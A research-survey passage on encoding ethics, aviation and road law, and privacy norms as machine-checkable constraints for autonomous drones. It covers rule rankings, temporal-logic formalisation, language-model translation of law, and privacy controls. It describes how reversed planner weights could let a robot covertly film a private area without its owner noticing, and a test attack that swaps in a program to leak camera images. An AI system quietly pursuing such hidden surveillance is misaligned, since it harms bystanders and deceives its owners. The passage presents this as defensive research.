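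The proofs also do not show that the ranking is right, because a model checker can prove that an agent obeys a wrong ranking too. The original paper accidentally includes an example. In a scenario where the brakes fail on a runway, the text gives damage to the drone itself rank 1 and a collision with a crewed aircraft rank 4, but the printed program reverses these numbers. Under the comparison rule, that program would make the drone continue straight towards the crewed aircraft to avoid damaging itself and the runway lights. The paper reports that the agent turned left into the lights, so the program that ran presumably had the right order.

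One answer is to have the people affected approve the rules. Dennis and Fisher describe a case in which that might not have helped. They worked on a smart-home program that was supposed to switch on the lights and evacuate people if there was a fire at night. It used a different ethical theory, under which a bad effect may not be the means to a good one. The designers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. Both numbers look sensible. But people needed the lights to find their way out, so the bad effect of using electricity was a means to their safety, and the program ruled out the evacuation. The designers had not foreseen this, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many others might have missed it too, especially people without training in how such programs reach decisions.

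### Exceptions and duties after a breach

Many legal rules already say what happens when they conflict or when someone breaks them. Legal logics have two ways to express this.

A *defeasible rule* holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. Under the Rules of the Air, as Dubot describes them, an aircraft with the right of way must keep its heading and speed. If the other aircraft is in distress, however, it must give way. In defeasible logic, this becomes

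r₁: right of way ⇒ hold course
r₂: other aircraft in distress ⇒ give way
r₂ > r₁

The arrow ⇒ means "normally leads to", and the last line gives the second rule priority. If the drone learns that the other aircraft is in distress, the conclusion "hold course" no longer follows. In ordinary logic, a new fact never removes an old conclusion, so the drone would have to hold course and give way at the same time. Logics in which new facts can remove old conclusions are called non-monotonic.

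Exceptions can have their own exceptions. In Bench-Capon's example, trains must keep moving, except that an eastbound train must wait at the tunnel unless the westbound train is far away. He notes that nesting exceptions like this is much shorter than writing a separate instruction for every combination of positions.

A *contrary-to-duty obligation* arises once someone has broken another obligation. An aircraft must stay in continuous contact with air traffic services, and if it loses contact, it must try to restore it by every other available means. The formula "□ Linked" cannot express the second duty. It becomes false when the link fails and stays false whatever the drone does next, so it does not distinguish a drone that tries to reconnect from one that flies on regardless. The specification needs a further rule:

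□(¬Linked → Reconnecting)

The symbol ¬ means "not". The rule can also lead to later steps. In Dubot's example, the aircraft holds its speed and heading for a few minutes while it tries to reconnect, then either continues or lands at a nearby aerodrome. A model that deletes all forbidden states cannot represent these instructions, because it contains no state in which the link is down.

ETHAN's ranking differs from both methods. A drone that gives way to an aircraft in distress breaks no rule, because the exception defeats the general rule. When ETHAN lands on a road, it violates the concerns about infrastructure and low flying, and it picks that plan because the others are worse. Contrary-to-duty obligations apply only after a breach, while all of ETHAN's concerns apply from the start.

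A specification for a real drone would probably need all of these, and researchers are starting to combine them with verification. *Formal Raising* (2026) reports that Ghosh and Smith combined deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, with formal verification and demonstrated the result in a case study of an autonomous drone.

### Dubot's eight rules

Dubot's draft code for civil drones shows how much work a ranking leaves to its author. He drew on the Rules of the Air, the performance targets of air traffic management and earlier codes for robots, including the three laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction. In shortened form, his rules are:

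| Rule | What the drone must do | Rules that override it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not injure people, or allow an injury without using the controls meant to prevent or lessen it | None |
| 2 | Stay in contact with authorised people, such as the operator and air traffic control, and obey them | 1 |
| 3 | Protect itself and other property | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Behave predictably | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | Follow the rules for surrounding traffic | 1, 2, 3 |
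| 6 | Know its identity and status and report them honestly | None stated |
| 7 | Not significantly reduce the performance of the air traffic system | 1, 2, 3 |
| 8 | Keep a complete record of its actions | None stated |

The list does not rank rules 4, 5 and 7 against each other. If a drone can follow the traffic rules only by making an unpredictable turn, the code does not establish which rule prevails. ETHAN's policy must rank every such pair. Dennis and colleagues recognise that this becomes difficult when two contexts with their own rankings overlap, because an agent may then face two concerns that no policy has compared.

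In Dubot's example, a crewed aircraft approaches a drone very quickly, and the drone can escape only by cutting across another drone that has the right of way. It breaks rule 5 and risks its own destruction under rule 3, because rule 1, which protects the people in the crewed aircraft, takes precedence. Dubot warns that other airspace users may exploit such rules. A pilot who knows that drones always move aside could push through. As a remedy, he proposes examining the records kept under rule 8 after the flight.

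He also offers a shorter code in which obedience comes first, safety second and predictability third. If the operator orders the parcel drone to land immediately while it is over the playground, the drone refuses under the eight rules but lands under the shorter code. Dubot thinks the public may accept autonomous flight more easily at first if a human order can override any other decision. This has some merit, since the operator might know that the playground is empty when the drone's sensors report people there. But putting obedience first is hard to reconcile with his statement that safety is always the highest priority in aviation and not subject to trade-offs.

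Changing the order of the rules can also change how a drone flies. *REBAR* (2026), a framework for scoring the ethical behaviour of autonomous systems, includes two runs of a military search drone that differed only in the drone's priorities. The drone made different decisions and flew different paths.

### Is an outranked rule still hard?

The main objection to ranking is that a rule that another can override is no longer a hard constraint. Dennis and colleagues seem to concede this, because they call their ranked concerns "soft constraints". Their supporters could reply that the top rule stays absolute and that the others yield only when no compliant plan exists.

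The second half of this reply is largely right. A plan that violates nothing beats every plan that violates something, however much time or money the violation would save. When such a plan exists, a ranking is exactly as strict as a block. The two differ only when every plan breaks a rule, because a block then leaves no plan at all. Ranked rules are therefore much stricter than the penalties in the Constitutional Controller, where avoiding a long enough detour could justify almost any violation.

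But the top rule is not absolute in ETHAN. If there are people at every site within reach, the agent still picks one. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) contrasts this with Ronald Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", which prohibits any plan that violates an ethical constraint. Arkin designed his governor for autonomous weapons, which always have the option of not firing, but a drone without power has to come down somewhere.

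A top rule can therefore be absolute only if the drone can always obey it. Dubot's first rule comes close on one reading, under which a drone that cannot prevent an injury must at least use the controls meant to prevent or lessen it, such as a parachute. The drone could obey this rule even when every landing site has people on it, provided the parachute works. Dubot admits that someone still has to specify which controls count.

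The reply also depends on which plans the planner considers. ETHAN requests plans that achieve the current goal. In the printed runway program, the goal is to complete the mission, and all three emergency plans achieve it. If the parcel drone's goal is to deliver the parcel and every lawful route is closed, a planner that returns only delivery routes will return only unlawful ones. The agent will then choose the least grave violation, even though it could have flown home. To prevent this, the planner must always include abandoning the delivery as an option.

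A company can also cause the emergency itself. If it sends out drones with barely enough charge, a headwind may leave them with only forbidden landing sites, and each drone will correctly choose the least bad one. A minimum charge for take-off can prevent this, whereas the ranking cannot correct a decision the company made before the flight. The minimum can be a hard constraint without exceptions, because a drone on the ground can always stay there.

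## Can legal rules be written precisely enough for a machine?

A drone can obey a minimum-charge rule because its battery gauge gives it a number to check. Most aviation law is written in prose, so somebody has to translate it into conditions that software can check before the software can block, score or rank a violation.

In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011) translated some of the UK's Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words plus illustrations, into temporal logic. They then modelled a simple software agent that flies an aircraft and used a model checker to test it against those rules. They reasoned that regulators already have a settled way to certify an airframe and its flight controls, but an uncrewed aircraft may have no pilot making the decisions, so its manufacturer should show that the software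 decides as the rules require a pilot to decide.

They formalised three rules:

- two aircraft approaching each other head-on must both turn right;
- an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise;
- an aircraft must not taxi at an aerodrome without permission.

Webster and colleagues wanted rules that were clear, mattered to an ordinary flight and could conflict. They left out rules that specify heights or distances, because their model contained neither, and rules that depend on likelihood, expectation or another pilot's intentions. The three rules they chose are therefore among the easier ones in the document, but even these needed a good deal of interpretation.

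### The head-on rule, from sentence to formula

The head-on rule applies when two aircraft in the air approach "head-on, or approximately so" and there is "danger of collision". Each must then "alter its course to the right". The first formula for this was

□(objectIsApproaching → direction = Right)

At every moment, if an object is approaching, the aircraft's direction is right. Most of the legal wording has disappeared into two variables:

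| Words of the rule | What stands for them | What the formula leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "head-on, or approximately so" | A yes-or-no signal from the sensors | The angle at which an approach stops being head-on |
| "danger of collision" | The same signal | How near or how likely the collision must be |
| "each" | The aircraft's own direction | The other aircraft's duty |
| "alter its course to the right" | direction = Right | How far to turn |

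The formula also requires the turn to happen at the moment the signal appears. No aircraft can change course that fast, so "direction" can only mean the course the software has chosen.

Another choice was whether the rule concerns the world or what the agent believes about it. Webster and colleagues rewrote it as

□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

where B again means "the agent believes". As with ETHAN, an aircraft whose sensors miss something can satisfy this version and still hit it. That is defensible as a reading of the pilot's duty, since nobody can turn away from an aircraft they have no way of seeing. But aviation law also requires people to look. Sogokon and colleagues quote an American rule that everyone operating an aircraft must maintain "vigilance", and the belief version needs a companion rule of that kind.

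The people formalising the rule then had to decide whether it has unwritten exceptions. Suppose the other aircraft drops its left wing and starts to turn left. If the drone turns right, both go to the same side. Webster and colleagues say that a competent pilot would turn left, and that pilots call this judgement airmanship. They split the rule into two cases, so that the drone turns left if the other aircraft intends to turn left and otherwise turns right. The model checker confirmed that the agent did this. An agent that followed the original formula would fail the new one, although both are meant to express the same sentence of law.

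The aerodrome rule conflicts with the head-on rule when an intruder appears near an airfield. The first formula for left turns exempts an aircraft when something is approaching it. The legal sentence, as the paper quotes it, has no such exemption, so the researchers decided which rule gives way. The later version, which is about beliefs, omits the exemption, so as written, the rules could require an agent both to turn right and not to turn right. The model checker passed both formulas, presumably because the agent never held all the relevant beliefs at once.

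To test the method, Webster and colleagues planted a bug that stopped the agent from putting collision avoidance ahead of navigation. The agent turned right to avoid the intruder and then left to get back on course, and the model checker caught the bug. This is evidence that model checking finds programs that break a formula. As with ETHAN's ranking, model checking can't show that the formula is right, and *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls such checks against the Rules of the Air "necessary, though not sufficient".

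A follow-up shows how far a formula can drift from its sentence. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, wrote the head-on rule as

□(B intruderAircraft → ◇ B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

The formula requires that whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes that it has entered its emergency avoidance phase. The formula omits the right turn because the researchers assume that a separate planner will choose it. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that reacts ten minutes later also satisfies the formula. A time limit such as ◇[0,2] would fix that, but the legal text doesn't specify how long the limit should be.

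Webster and colleagues use the same formula for two other duties: to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, and not to fly so close to other aircraft that it creates a danger of one. They argue the formula is adequate because entering the avoidance phase is the only thing their agent can do. On that reasoning, less has to be proved about a drone with fewer means of escape. The duty not to create danger also applies before there is an intruder to avoid, and for that period they again rely on the planner.

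### Vague standards and the choice of a number

Lawmakers deliberately use vague terms such as "endanger", "careless" and "reasonable care" because they can't list every dangerous act. Under a German rule, for example, a driver changing lanes to overtake must not endanger anyone following. According to Sogokon and colleagues, Rizaldi and colleagues had to define "endangered" exactly before a computer could check this rule, and called this step *concretisation*. It usually means replacing a vague term with a number.

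For the parcel drone, an engineer might replace "do not endanger people" with "stay at least 10 metres from any bystander". The new rule forbids hovering 9 metres from the stranger in still air, even though this may endanger nobody. It also allows a drone with a cracked propeller to fly 11 metres from a crowd, which endangers the people in it. Adding conditions on wind, weight and faults would bring the new rule closer to the original, but each condition would also need a number.

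The numbers used to make a rule precise can come from a different rule. Webster and colleagues needed a safe distance between aircraft and assumed 500 feet, which they took from a rule about low flying. That distance may be sensible, but it isn't in the rule about creating a danger of collision.

Replacing a vague term with a poorly chosen condition that a program can check can change what a rule prohibits. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) encodes a safety code for model aircraft that forbids flying in a "careless or reckless manner". The program classifies a flight as careless or reckless if there is a prior history of violation. Someone with a clean record can therefore fly recklessly without breaking the encoded rule, while someone with one old offence breaks it on every flight.

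An engineer can propose a numerical threshold for a legal rule, but has no authority to make it law. If a manufacturer sets a minimum distance of 10 metres from people, a court can still find that its drone endangered somebody at 11. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of automated driving, describes work in which legal experts check that the thresholds in formal traffic rules are legally defensible. Such checks make a court more likely to accept a threshold, but don't guarantee it. A legislature, or a regulator with powers to make rules, can settle the threshold in advance, while courts can usually settle it only after something has gone wrong.

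Some German road rules specify a number, while others leave it to be decided. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects twenty rules from German court decisions about a single road marking, the solid white line. One forbids a driver to stop less than 3 metres from the line, which a car can measure without its maker having to choose the figure. Another allows overtaking if the driver keeps a "sufficient distance" from other road users, so the maker still has to choose a distance.

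### Rules about attention and skill

Many rules describe what a competent person does rather than where an aircraft should be. Sogokon and colleagues say that requirements that refer to whether a pilot of a certain skill can perform some task cannot currently be formalised. Engineers can instead write a rule about something measurable that usually goes with the skill.

For example, Webster and colleagues interviewed aviation experts, who said that an aircraft's commander must pay attention to instructions from air traffic control. The formula for this is

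□◇ B polled(atc)

The agent must keep checking its air traffic control subsystem for messages as long as it flies, but it could ignore every message and still satisfy the formula. If controllers told the parcel drone to leave because a helicopter was coming, this rule would only require the drone to retrieve the order. The specification needs further rules for responding to each kind of instruction, but an experienced pilot can also respond sensibly to an instruction that nobody anticipated.

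A rule about weather has a similar gap. In some cases, an aircraft that can't reach its destination by radio must not set off if the forecasts its commander can reasonably obtain show poor visibility or low cloud. Webster and colleagues' formula applies only if the agent believes that the visibility is poor or the cloud is low. An agent that never looks at a forecast has no such belief, so the formula doesn't prevent it from taking off.

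The same formula is also too strict. As printed, it requires an agent grounded by fog to stay grounded forever, even if the fog lifts an hour later. The legal rule only forbids starting the flight while the weather reports and forecasts are bad.

Translating a rule into a program can also remove words that leave room for judgement. The model-aircraft code tells pilots to use a spotter, a second person who watches the sky, "when appropriate". The program in *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* applies a different, more cautious rule, reporting a violation whenever there is a human-carrying aircraft and no spotter.

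### Exceptions that depend on permission or purpose

The Rules of the Air forbid flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, except with the written permission of the Civil Aviation Authority. Webster and colleagues left this exception out of their formula. If the rule applied to the parcel drone, which cruises about 200 feet above the houses, the formula would make the drone begin an emergency manoeuvre at the first roof, even if its operator had permission.

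This exception is easy to add in outline:

□(Within500 ∧ ¬Permitted → ◇[0,2] Avoiding)

The hard part is defining "Permitted". A permission has an issuer, a holder, an area, dates and conditions. If the authority issues it as a signed digital record with a field for each of these, the drone can check them all. If it is a letter that allows flights "as necessary for the survey", somebody has to interpret it first. The aerodrome rule's "unless told otherwise" has the same problem, because a traffic pattern, a ground signal or a controller can each permit a right turn. Webster and colleagues represented all three with one yes-or-no variable.

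Purpose is harder to check than permission. A drone searching a park for a missing child can fly the same path with the same camera as one filming the park for fun, so onboard sensors cannot tell the two flights apart. The software has to rely on the purpose the operator declares, and an operator can evade the rule by lying unless a police or fire service confirms the mission.

Some laws even distinguish between good reasons for the same act. Under one of the German white-line rules, a driver must not cross the line to identify an offender whose offence had no harmful consequences. To apply this rule, software would need information about why the driver is crossing and how serious the offence was. A defeasible rule, which a stronger rule can override, can represent this exception, but someone must supply those facts.

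### What road-traffic law has achieved

Researchers have formalised much more of road law than of air law. According to Manas and colleagues, one group translated German motorway rules on following distance and overtaking into temporal logic, and then rules on priority and traffic lights at urban junctions. Rizaldi and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify rules such as keeping a safe distance. In 2021, the US Federal Highway Administration started work on a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles. Manas and colleagues find that encoding a whole traffic code is arduous, and that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway driving.

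The task is easier on roads because authorities have marked many of the legal categories there. A camera can see a lane, a stop line or a no-overtaking sign. But the edge of a "congested area", which affects an aircraft's minimum height, isn't physically marked, so a drone depends on a map that shows it.

Even a solid white line, which resembles a geofence for cars, needs interpretation, because "do not cross" does not fully specify the rule. Under the German rules, neither the car nor its load may stick out over a solid centre line. A properly stowed load is exempt if keeping it on the near side would endanger traffic to the right and letting it stick out would not endanger oncoming traffic. Courts have had much less time to make such decisions about drones, so a formula for a drone rule may look complete only because few courts have examined the rule.

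Some temporal logics also let software calculate a vehicle's margin to a limit, much as a barrier filter does. Manas and colleagues suggest that such margins help with terms like "sufficient distance", but somebody must first choose the distance.

### Mobileye's model and the question of blame

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, made "reasonable care" more concrete on its own initiative. Sogokon and colleagues list the five rules on which its model, *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), is based. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must treat right of way as something others give, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. "Recklessly" and "take care" are still vague, so Mobileye's researchers used a mathematical model of the vehicles to define notions such as the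 minimum safe distance.

Two drones flying in line show what such a definition involves. The parcel drone follows another, both at 12 metres per second. As calculated earlier, the parcel drone travels 6 metres before it starts braking and 18 while braking. If the drone in front brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 9 metres, so the safe gap is 6 + 18 − 9 = 15 metres. If the designer assumes that the leader brakes no harder than the follower, the gap shrinks to 6 metres. The formula is physics, but deciding how hard the leader can be expected to brake is partly a judgement about what is reasonable.

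Sogokon and colleagues report the objection that RSS focuses on keeping the automated car from causing an accident, and so from being blamed for one, instead of avoiding accidents altogether. In the drone example, suppose the leader hits a cable and stops dead. The parcel drone needs 24 metres to stop but has only 15, so it crashes even though it complied with its distance rule. The last of the five rules partly addresses this by requiring the drone to swerve if it can do so safely, but it may not be able to on a narrow route between forbidden gardens.

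A model based on blame is practical because a car that kept enough distance for every conceivable event could hardly move in traffic. It also fits how courts work, since they too ask who was at fault. But it suits drones less well than cars. When two drones collide, the wreckage may fall on a bystander, whose injuries are the same even if the second drone kept the agreed distance. A regulator might therefore want the 24-metre gap even though the shorter one would protect the operator from blame.

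### Having language models translate the law

Translating rules by hand is slow, so researchers have turned to large language models. Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to turn their twenty white-line rules into Prolog, a programming language in which rules are logic clauses. Their prompt has four stages:

1. Identify who must or must not do what, with the conditions and exceptions.
2. Describe the scene, including facts the rule takes for granted, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.
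3. Convert the description into logic.
4. Output the program with an explanation that a person can review.

They compared the four-stage prompt with two simpler prompts that each included 19 worked examples. One took the rules in ordinary language and the other in a restricted form of English. People judged whether each program ran and meant the same as the original rule. The four-stage prompt got 15 of the 20 right, against 12 for ordinary language and 11 for restricted English. The four-stage and ordinary-language prompts differed on only five rules, and the four-stage prompt did better on four of them, so the evidence that it is better overall is weak.

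The errors are more informative than the scores. For one rule, the ordinary-language prompt produced "and" where the law meant "or", the same error that led the drone program to bar only no-fly zones that were burning. No method captured the causal link in a rule that forbids starting to overtake where the lane is so narrow that the driver would have to cross the line. None could handle a rule that lets pedestrians trust that no car will come from the wrong side. Webster and colleagues had set aside this kind of expectation fifteen years earlier.

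Zin and colleagues also found that the model tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition, because plain Prolog has no operators for time. It often translated "unless" correctly but did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules prevails. It translated "safe distance" into a condition called safe_distance with no number, which is faithful to the law but not something a car can act on.

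Although the paper describes the translation as needing no human intervention, the model received a list of 60 terms from earlier translations done by hand, and people had to find the five wrong programs. Zin and colleagues accept that experts are still essential for checking the results.

In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) report much higher accuracy for drones on an easier task, translating an operator's instructions rather than legislation into signal temporal logic. They trained a small language model on 20,000 pairs of sentences and formulas from an existing dataset and tested it on another 4,000. The model produced exactly the right formula 98.0 per cent of the time, up from 45.2 per cent before training, but still got about 80 of the 4,000 wrong.

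Training the model to write out its reasoning before the formula seems to have helped. Without this, the trained model scored 93.3 per cent. (The text claims an improvement of 5.8 percentage points, but the figures in its table give 4.7.)

Translating an instruction into a formula can lose the order of events, as one of the paper's examples shows. The instruction tells the drone to reach a goal and to visit one of two intermediate targets "along the way". The formula requires both visits but not their order, so a drone could fly to the goal first and the target afterwards, although in the simulation it happened to fly in the right order. A legal rule that requires clearance before entry would not serve its purpose if its translation dropped the order. In another example, the system preserved such a condition by using "until" to keep the drone out of a corridor before it had visited an authorisation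 area.

Ping and colleagues also try to repair instructions that the drone can't carry out. A solver first finds a small set of conflicting requirements. The language model then chooses whether to relax the time limit or the condition itself, and the solver calculates by how much. When a drone could not get round an obstacle and reach its goal within 20 seconds, the system extended the deadline to 30. It never relaxes obstacle avoidance or no-fly zones, which remain hard constraints.

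This division works for missions but is risky for law, where a deadline can itself be the safety rule. For example, "leave the zone within 30 seconds of a helicopter appearing" looks much like "reach the goal within 20 seconds". Someone has to mark the helicopter deadline as fixed, or the repair might extend it.

In a real search-and-rescue flight, a drone covered three areas within 60 seconds and stayed out of five no-fly zones that were already on its map. The flight shows that a drone can follow translated instructions, but it doesn't test whether anyone can derive the zones from legislation.

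### A search assistant for drone regulation

Language models can also help people find and read the rules without producing constraints for a drone to obey. Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, built an assistant for EASA's material on assessing the risk of drone operations. It finds the most relevant passages in the official text, gives them to a language model, and shows its sources beside the answer. The designers limit it to supporting human assessors, who remain responsible for the decisions.

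In one test, the assistant classified five planned operations, with ten runs for each answer. It was right 81.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 66.6 per cent of the time when identifying the regulatory route an operation should follow. Immordino and colleagues attribute the lower figure to questions of interpretation. The test is too small to support precise percentages, and 66.6 per cent can't be a simple share of five operations.

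In a separate test of the search function, questions that used the regulation's own wording always retrieved the right passage, but the retrieved text fully supported only half of the answers. When the search worked poorly, the assistant tended to give plausible answers that left out conditions, exceptions or numerical thresholds. Those omissions could turn a correct summary into bad legal advice. An assessor can catch them by opening the cited passage, so using the assistant this way is safer than sending a translated rule straight to an aircraft.

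### Which drone rules a formula can express

Engineers can now express a useful part of the law, provided that the necessary maps, sensors and records exist:

| Kind of rule | Example for the parcel drone | Can a formula express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Place, height or time of day | Stay 500 m from the helipad | Yes |
| Distance from people or aircraft | Keep 10 m from bystanders | Yes |
| Order, deadline or duty after an event | Leave within 30 seconds of a helicopter appearing | Yes |
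| Permission | Enter the zone only with clearance | Yes, if the drone can check a record |
| Purpose | Enter only for a rescue | Only as the operator declares it |
| Vague standard | Do not endanger people | Only through numbers that somebody chooses |
| Attention or skill | Respond to controllers as a competent pilot would | Only in part, through measurable substitutes |
| Open-ended exception | Depart from a rule when safety requires it | Only for emergencies listed in advance |

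Systems such as ProMis and CoLa can assign probabilities to the conditions in these formulas, but someone still has to define the conditions first. Terms such as "private" are also hard to measure.

The most workable approach to vague standards is to keep two rules. The drone enforces the 10-metre distance, and the operator still has a duty not to endanger people. The distance is then only a minimum, so a company can't defend a dangerous flight merely by showing that its drone never came within 10 metres of anyone. This only works if the distance is large enough to prevent most of the harm, because the wider duty doesn't control what the drone does during the flight.

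Open-ended exceptions are harder to divide in this way. A drone can depart from a rule for an unforeseen reason only if its designers have given it a general way to judge when safety requires doing so, and they would then have to define "safety" precisely enough for a machine.

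## Can privacy and social norms be turned into constraints?

A parcel drone can stay within every boundary and distance limit on its route and still film people in their gardens or make them uneasy. To forbid that, engineers have to measure something other than the drone's position, such as what its camera captures, what happens to the images, or how the people below react.

### Why a no-fly zone is not a no-look zone

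How much a camera sees depends on the width of its sensor, d, and the focal length of its lens, f. Pillai, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Privadome*, use a standard formula for half of the viewing angle:

θ = arctan(d / 2f)

A camera with sensor width d and focal length f, pointing straight down from height h over flat ground, sees h × d / 2f metres to each side. If the parcel drone's camera has a sensor 13.2 mm wide and an 8.8 mm lens, then from 60 metres it sees 60 × 13.2 / 17.6 = 45 metres to each side. A drone passing 30 metres from a fenced garden would film the nearest 15 metres of it without entering the airspace above it, so a geofence around the garden would not trigger.

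An engineer could turn the geofence into a no-look zone by moving it 45 metres outwards, but then there would be no legal path along a suburban street with gardens on both sides. The 45 metres is also enough only while the drone flies level. If the camera is fixed to the body and the drone leans 10 degrees sideways in a turn or a gust, the view reaches 64 metres on one side and 30 on the other. The margin has to allow for this, just as the braking margin had to allow for delay and position error.

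The formula gives the area in the picture, but not whether anyone in it is recognisable. If the image is 4,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 2 centimetres of ground, so a person's shoulders span about 20 pixels. That is too few to recognise a face, but a viewer could still see that somebody was sunbathing behind a particular house, and the address would probably reveal who it was.

### Routes that keep away from private places

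Treating every private place as a no-fly zone can leave a drone with no route at all. In *Advanced Algorithms for Autonomous Guidance of Solar-powered UAVs*, Li (2024) therefore gives each place a hard core and a soft ring. The drone may never enter the core, which extends c₁ metres from the centre. Between c₁ and c₂ metres it may fly, but it incurs a penalty that rises from 0 at the outer edge to 1 at the core:

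F = (c₂ − E) / (c₂ − c₁)

E is the drone's distance from the centre. The planner adds up F over the whole flight and all the private places, and picks the route with the lowest total. The sum doesn't include delay, so the planner never trades a garden's privacy for a faster delivery. A maximum flight time limits how far the drone can detour.

In a two-dimensional simulation, Li's planner had a total privacy penalty about 16 per cent lower than those of three other planners. This is unsurprising because the other planners treated the cores as obstacles but did not account for the rings. The result shows that accounting for the penalty during planning can reduce it, but not that the penalty measures privacy.

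The penalty is a poor measure of privacy from filming, because F depends on distance and ignores the camera. Suppose c₁ is 20 metres, c₂ is 100 metres, and the centre of a garden is 40 metres to the side of the drone's path. At a height of 60 metres, the drone is 72 metres from the centre and F is 0.35. If the drone climbs to 100 metres, it is 108 metres away and F drops to zero. But the camera then covers 75 metres to each side, so it probably films the whole garden, though in less detail. The penalty works better for noise, because a drone gets quieter with distance.

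### Pointing the camera elsewhere

A camera on a gimbal (a motorised mount) can turn independently of the drone. Turning it a little over 10 degrees to the right would keep the garden 30 metres to the left just out of the picture, but the view on the right would then reach about 65 metres, so the drone would film more of the neighbours on that side.

Shome, Kingston and Kavraki (2023), in *Robots as AI Double Agents*, show how a planner can take the camera's view into account. Their examples are a robot arm and a wheeled robot, both simulated, but the method is general. The planner multiplies the length of any stretch on which the camera sees a private region by a weight w, and divides the length of every other stretch by w. Suppose w is 2 and a robot has three routes:

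| Route | Length with the private region in view | Length without | Cost when protecting privacy | Cost with the weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 40 m | 60 m | 110 | 140 |
| Detour that avoids the view | 0 m | 160 m | 80 | 320 |
| Detour that keeps the view | 160 m | 0 m | 320 | 80 |

The protective weights make the robot take a detour that keeps the region out of its view, but if someone reverses them, it takes a detour that lets it watch the region the whole way. Shome and colleagues find that such a reversal sometimes changes the path length only slightly, so an owner who checks only the robot's efficiency might not notice. A drone that avoids filming private places needs a map of them, which would also help anyone who wanted to film them.

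The weights are a soft constraint, but Shome and colleagues also define a yes-or-no test that rules out certain positions altogether. For the parcel drone, this test could forbid any combination of position and camera angle that brings the playground into view. The planner would then have to keep track of where the camera points, and the drone would still need some way to navigate while the camera is pointed elsewhere or switched off.

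### Blurring images on board

If the camera has to stay on, software can alter the images before anyone sees them. *No Peeking through My Windows* (Fitwi, Chen and Zhu, 2019) describes a prototype that finds windows in a video and scrambles them. It turns each frame into black and white, on the assumption that the frame shows only windows and walls. It then looks for long horizontal and vertical lines, traces the outlines they form, and scrambles everything inside.

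This simple method can run on a very small computer. On a Raspberry Pi 3 B+, it processed 8.69 frames per second. Two standard detectors that Fitwi and colleagues trained for comparison processed 0.65 and 1.93. At 12 metres per second, the parcel drone would fly about 1.4 metres between frames processed by the simple method.

Fitwi and colleagues tested the prototype on 17,400 images, a third of which showed walls without windows. They report that it detected every window, with a false-positive rate of 10.67 per cent. But they say it cannot handle arched windows or windows in more complex walls, so the perfect score probably reflects the pictures they chose. The software also treats a window filmed from an angle of more than 60 degrees as several windows and scrambles it repeatedly, which matters because a drone descending beside a house films many windows from steep angles.

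False alarms are harmless if the software scrambles only a stored copy, but they could hide something the drone needs to see if the navigation software also uses the scrambled images. Missed windows matter more for privacy because a single clear frame can show what the other frames hide.

The scrambling is also reversible by design. Anyone with the same starting values can regenerate the pattern and restore the picture, which may be useful to an investigator but means that the image of the bedroom still exists. Fitwi and colleagues call the pattern chaotic, but their equations are linear and describe a slowly growing wave, so they cannot produce chaos in the mathematical sense. The pattern may therefore be easier to guess than they intended, and deleting the pixels would be safer.

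### Deciding which programs may receive images

Blurring an image doesn't protect privacy if another program on the drone can send out the original. Many drones run their autonomy software on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which programs exchange data by topic. The camera program publishes images under a topic name, and programs that subscribe to that topic receive them. *Privaros* (Beck, Vijeev and Ganapathy, 2020) treats privacy as a question of which programs may pass data to which others.

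In their system, also called Privaros, a "host" such as a campus or an apartment complex sets a policy for drones that visit its airspace. They give three examples:

- *process locally*: the navigation software may use the images, but no program may transmit or store them;
- *blur exported images*: images may leave the drone only after a blurring program has processed them;
- *use drone lanes*: a trusted program logs the drone's positions, so that the host can later check whether it stayed in its lane.

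Before take-off, the aviation authority's server sends the drone the policies of all the hosts along its route. Beck and colleagues built a mock-up of this step on India's online flight-permission portal. During the flight, the drone loads each policy when satellite positioning shows it entering the host's airspace, and unloads it on leaving.

Privaros enforces the policy in the drone's operating system. ROS has a security extension that restricts which topics a program may use, but two programs can bypass it by opening a direct connection or sharing a file. Privaros therefore modifies the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to refuse any exchange that the policy does not list. This makes "process locally" a hard constraint, because the connection between the camera and the network stays blocked however much opening it would help the mission.

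In a test attack, Beck and colleagues replaced a harmless program, which reported the camera's condition to the drone's owner, with one that sent the camera's images. The ROS extension accepted the substitute because it identified programs by their location on the disk. Privaros rejected it because it checks a digital fingerprint of the program. Privaros also blocked attempts to reach the camera through a direct connection. A protected part of the processor signs a report on the software that is running, so a host does not have to rely on the operator's account.

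These controls slow the software down, but not by much:

| Data sent between programs | Delay without the control | Delay with it |
|---|---|---|
| A large array | 16.3 ms | 17.2 ms |
| A single distance reading | 1.4 ms | 1.9 ms |
| A camera image, sent through a blurring program | 8.1 ms | 21.5 ms |

The blurring step added about 13 milliseconds, during which the parcel drone flies 16 centimetres, and raised the computer's power use by 8 per cent. But the program only blurred the whole frame slightly. Finding every face and number plate would take more computing.

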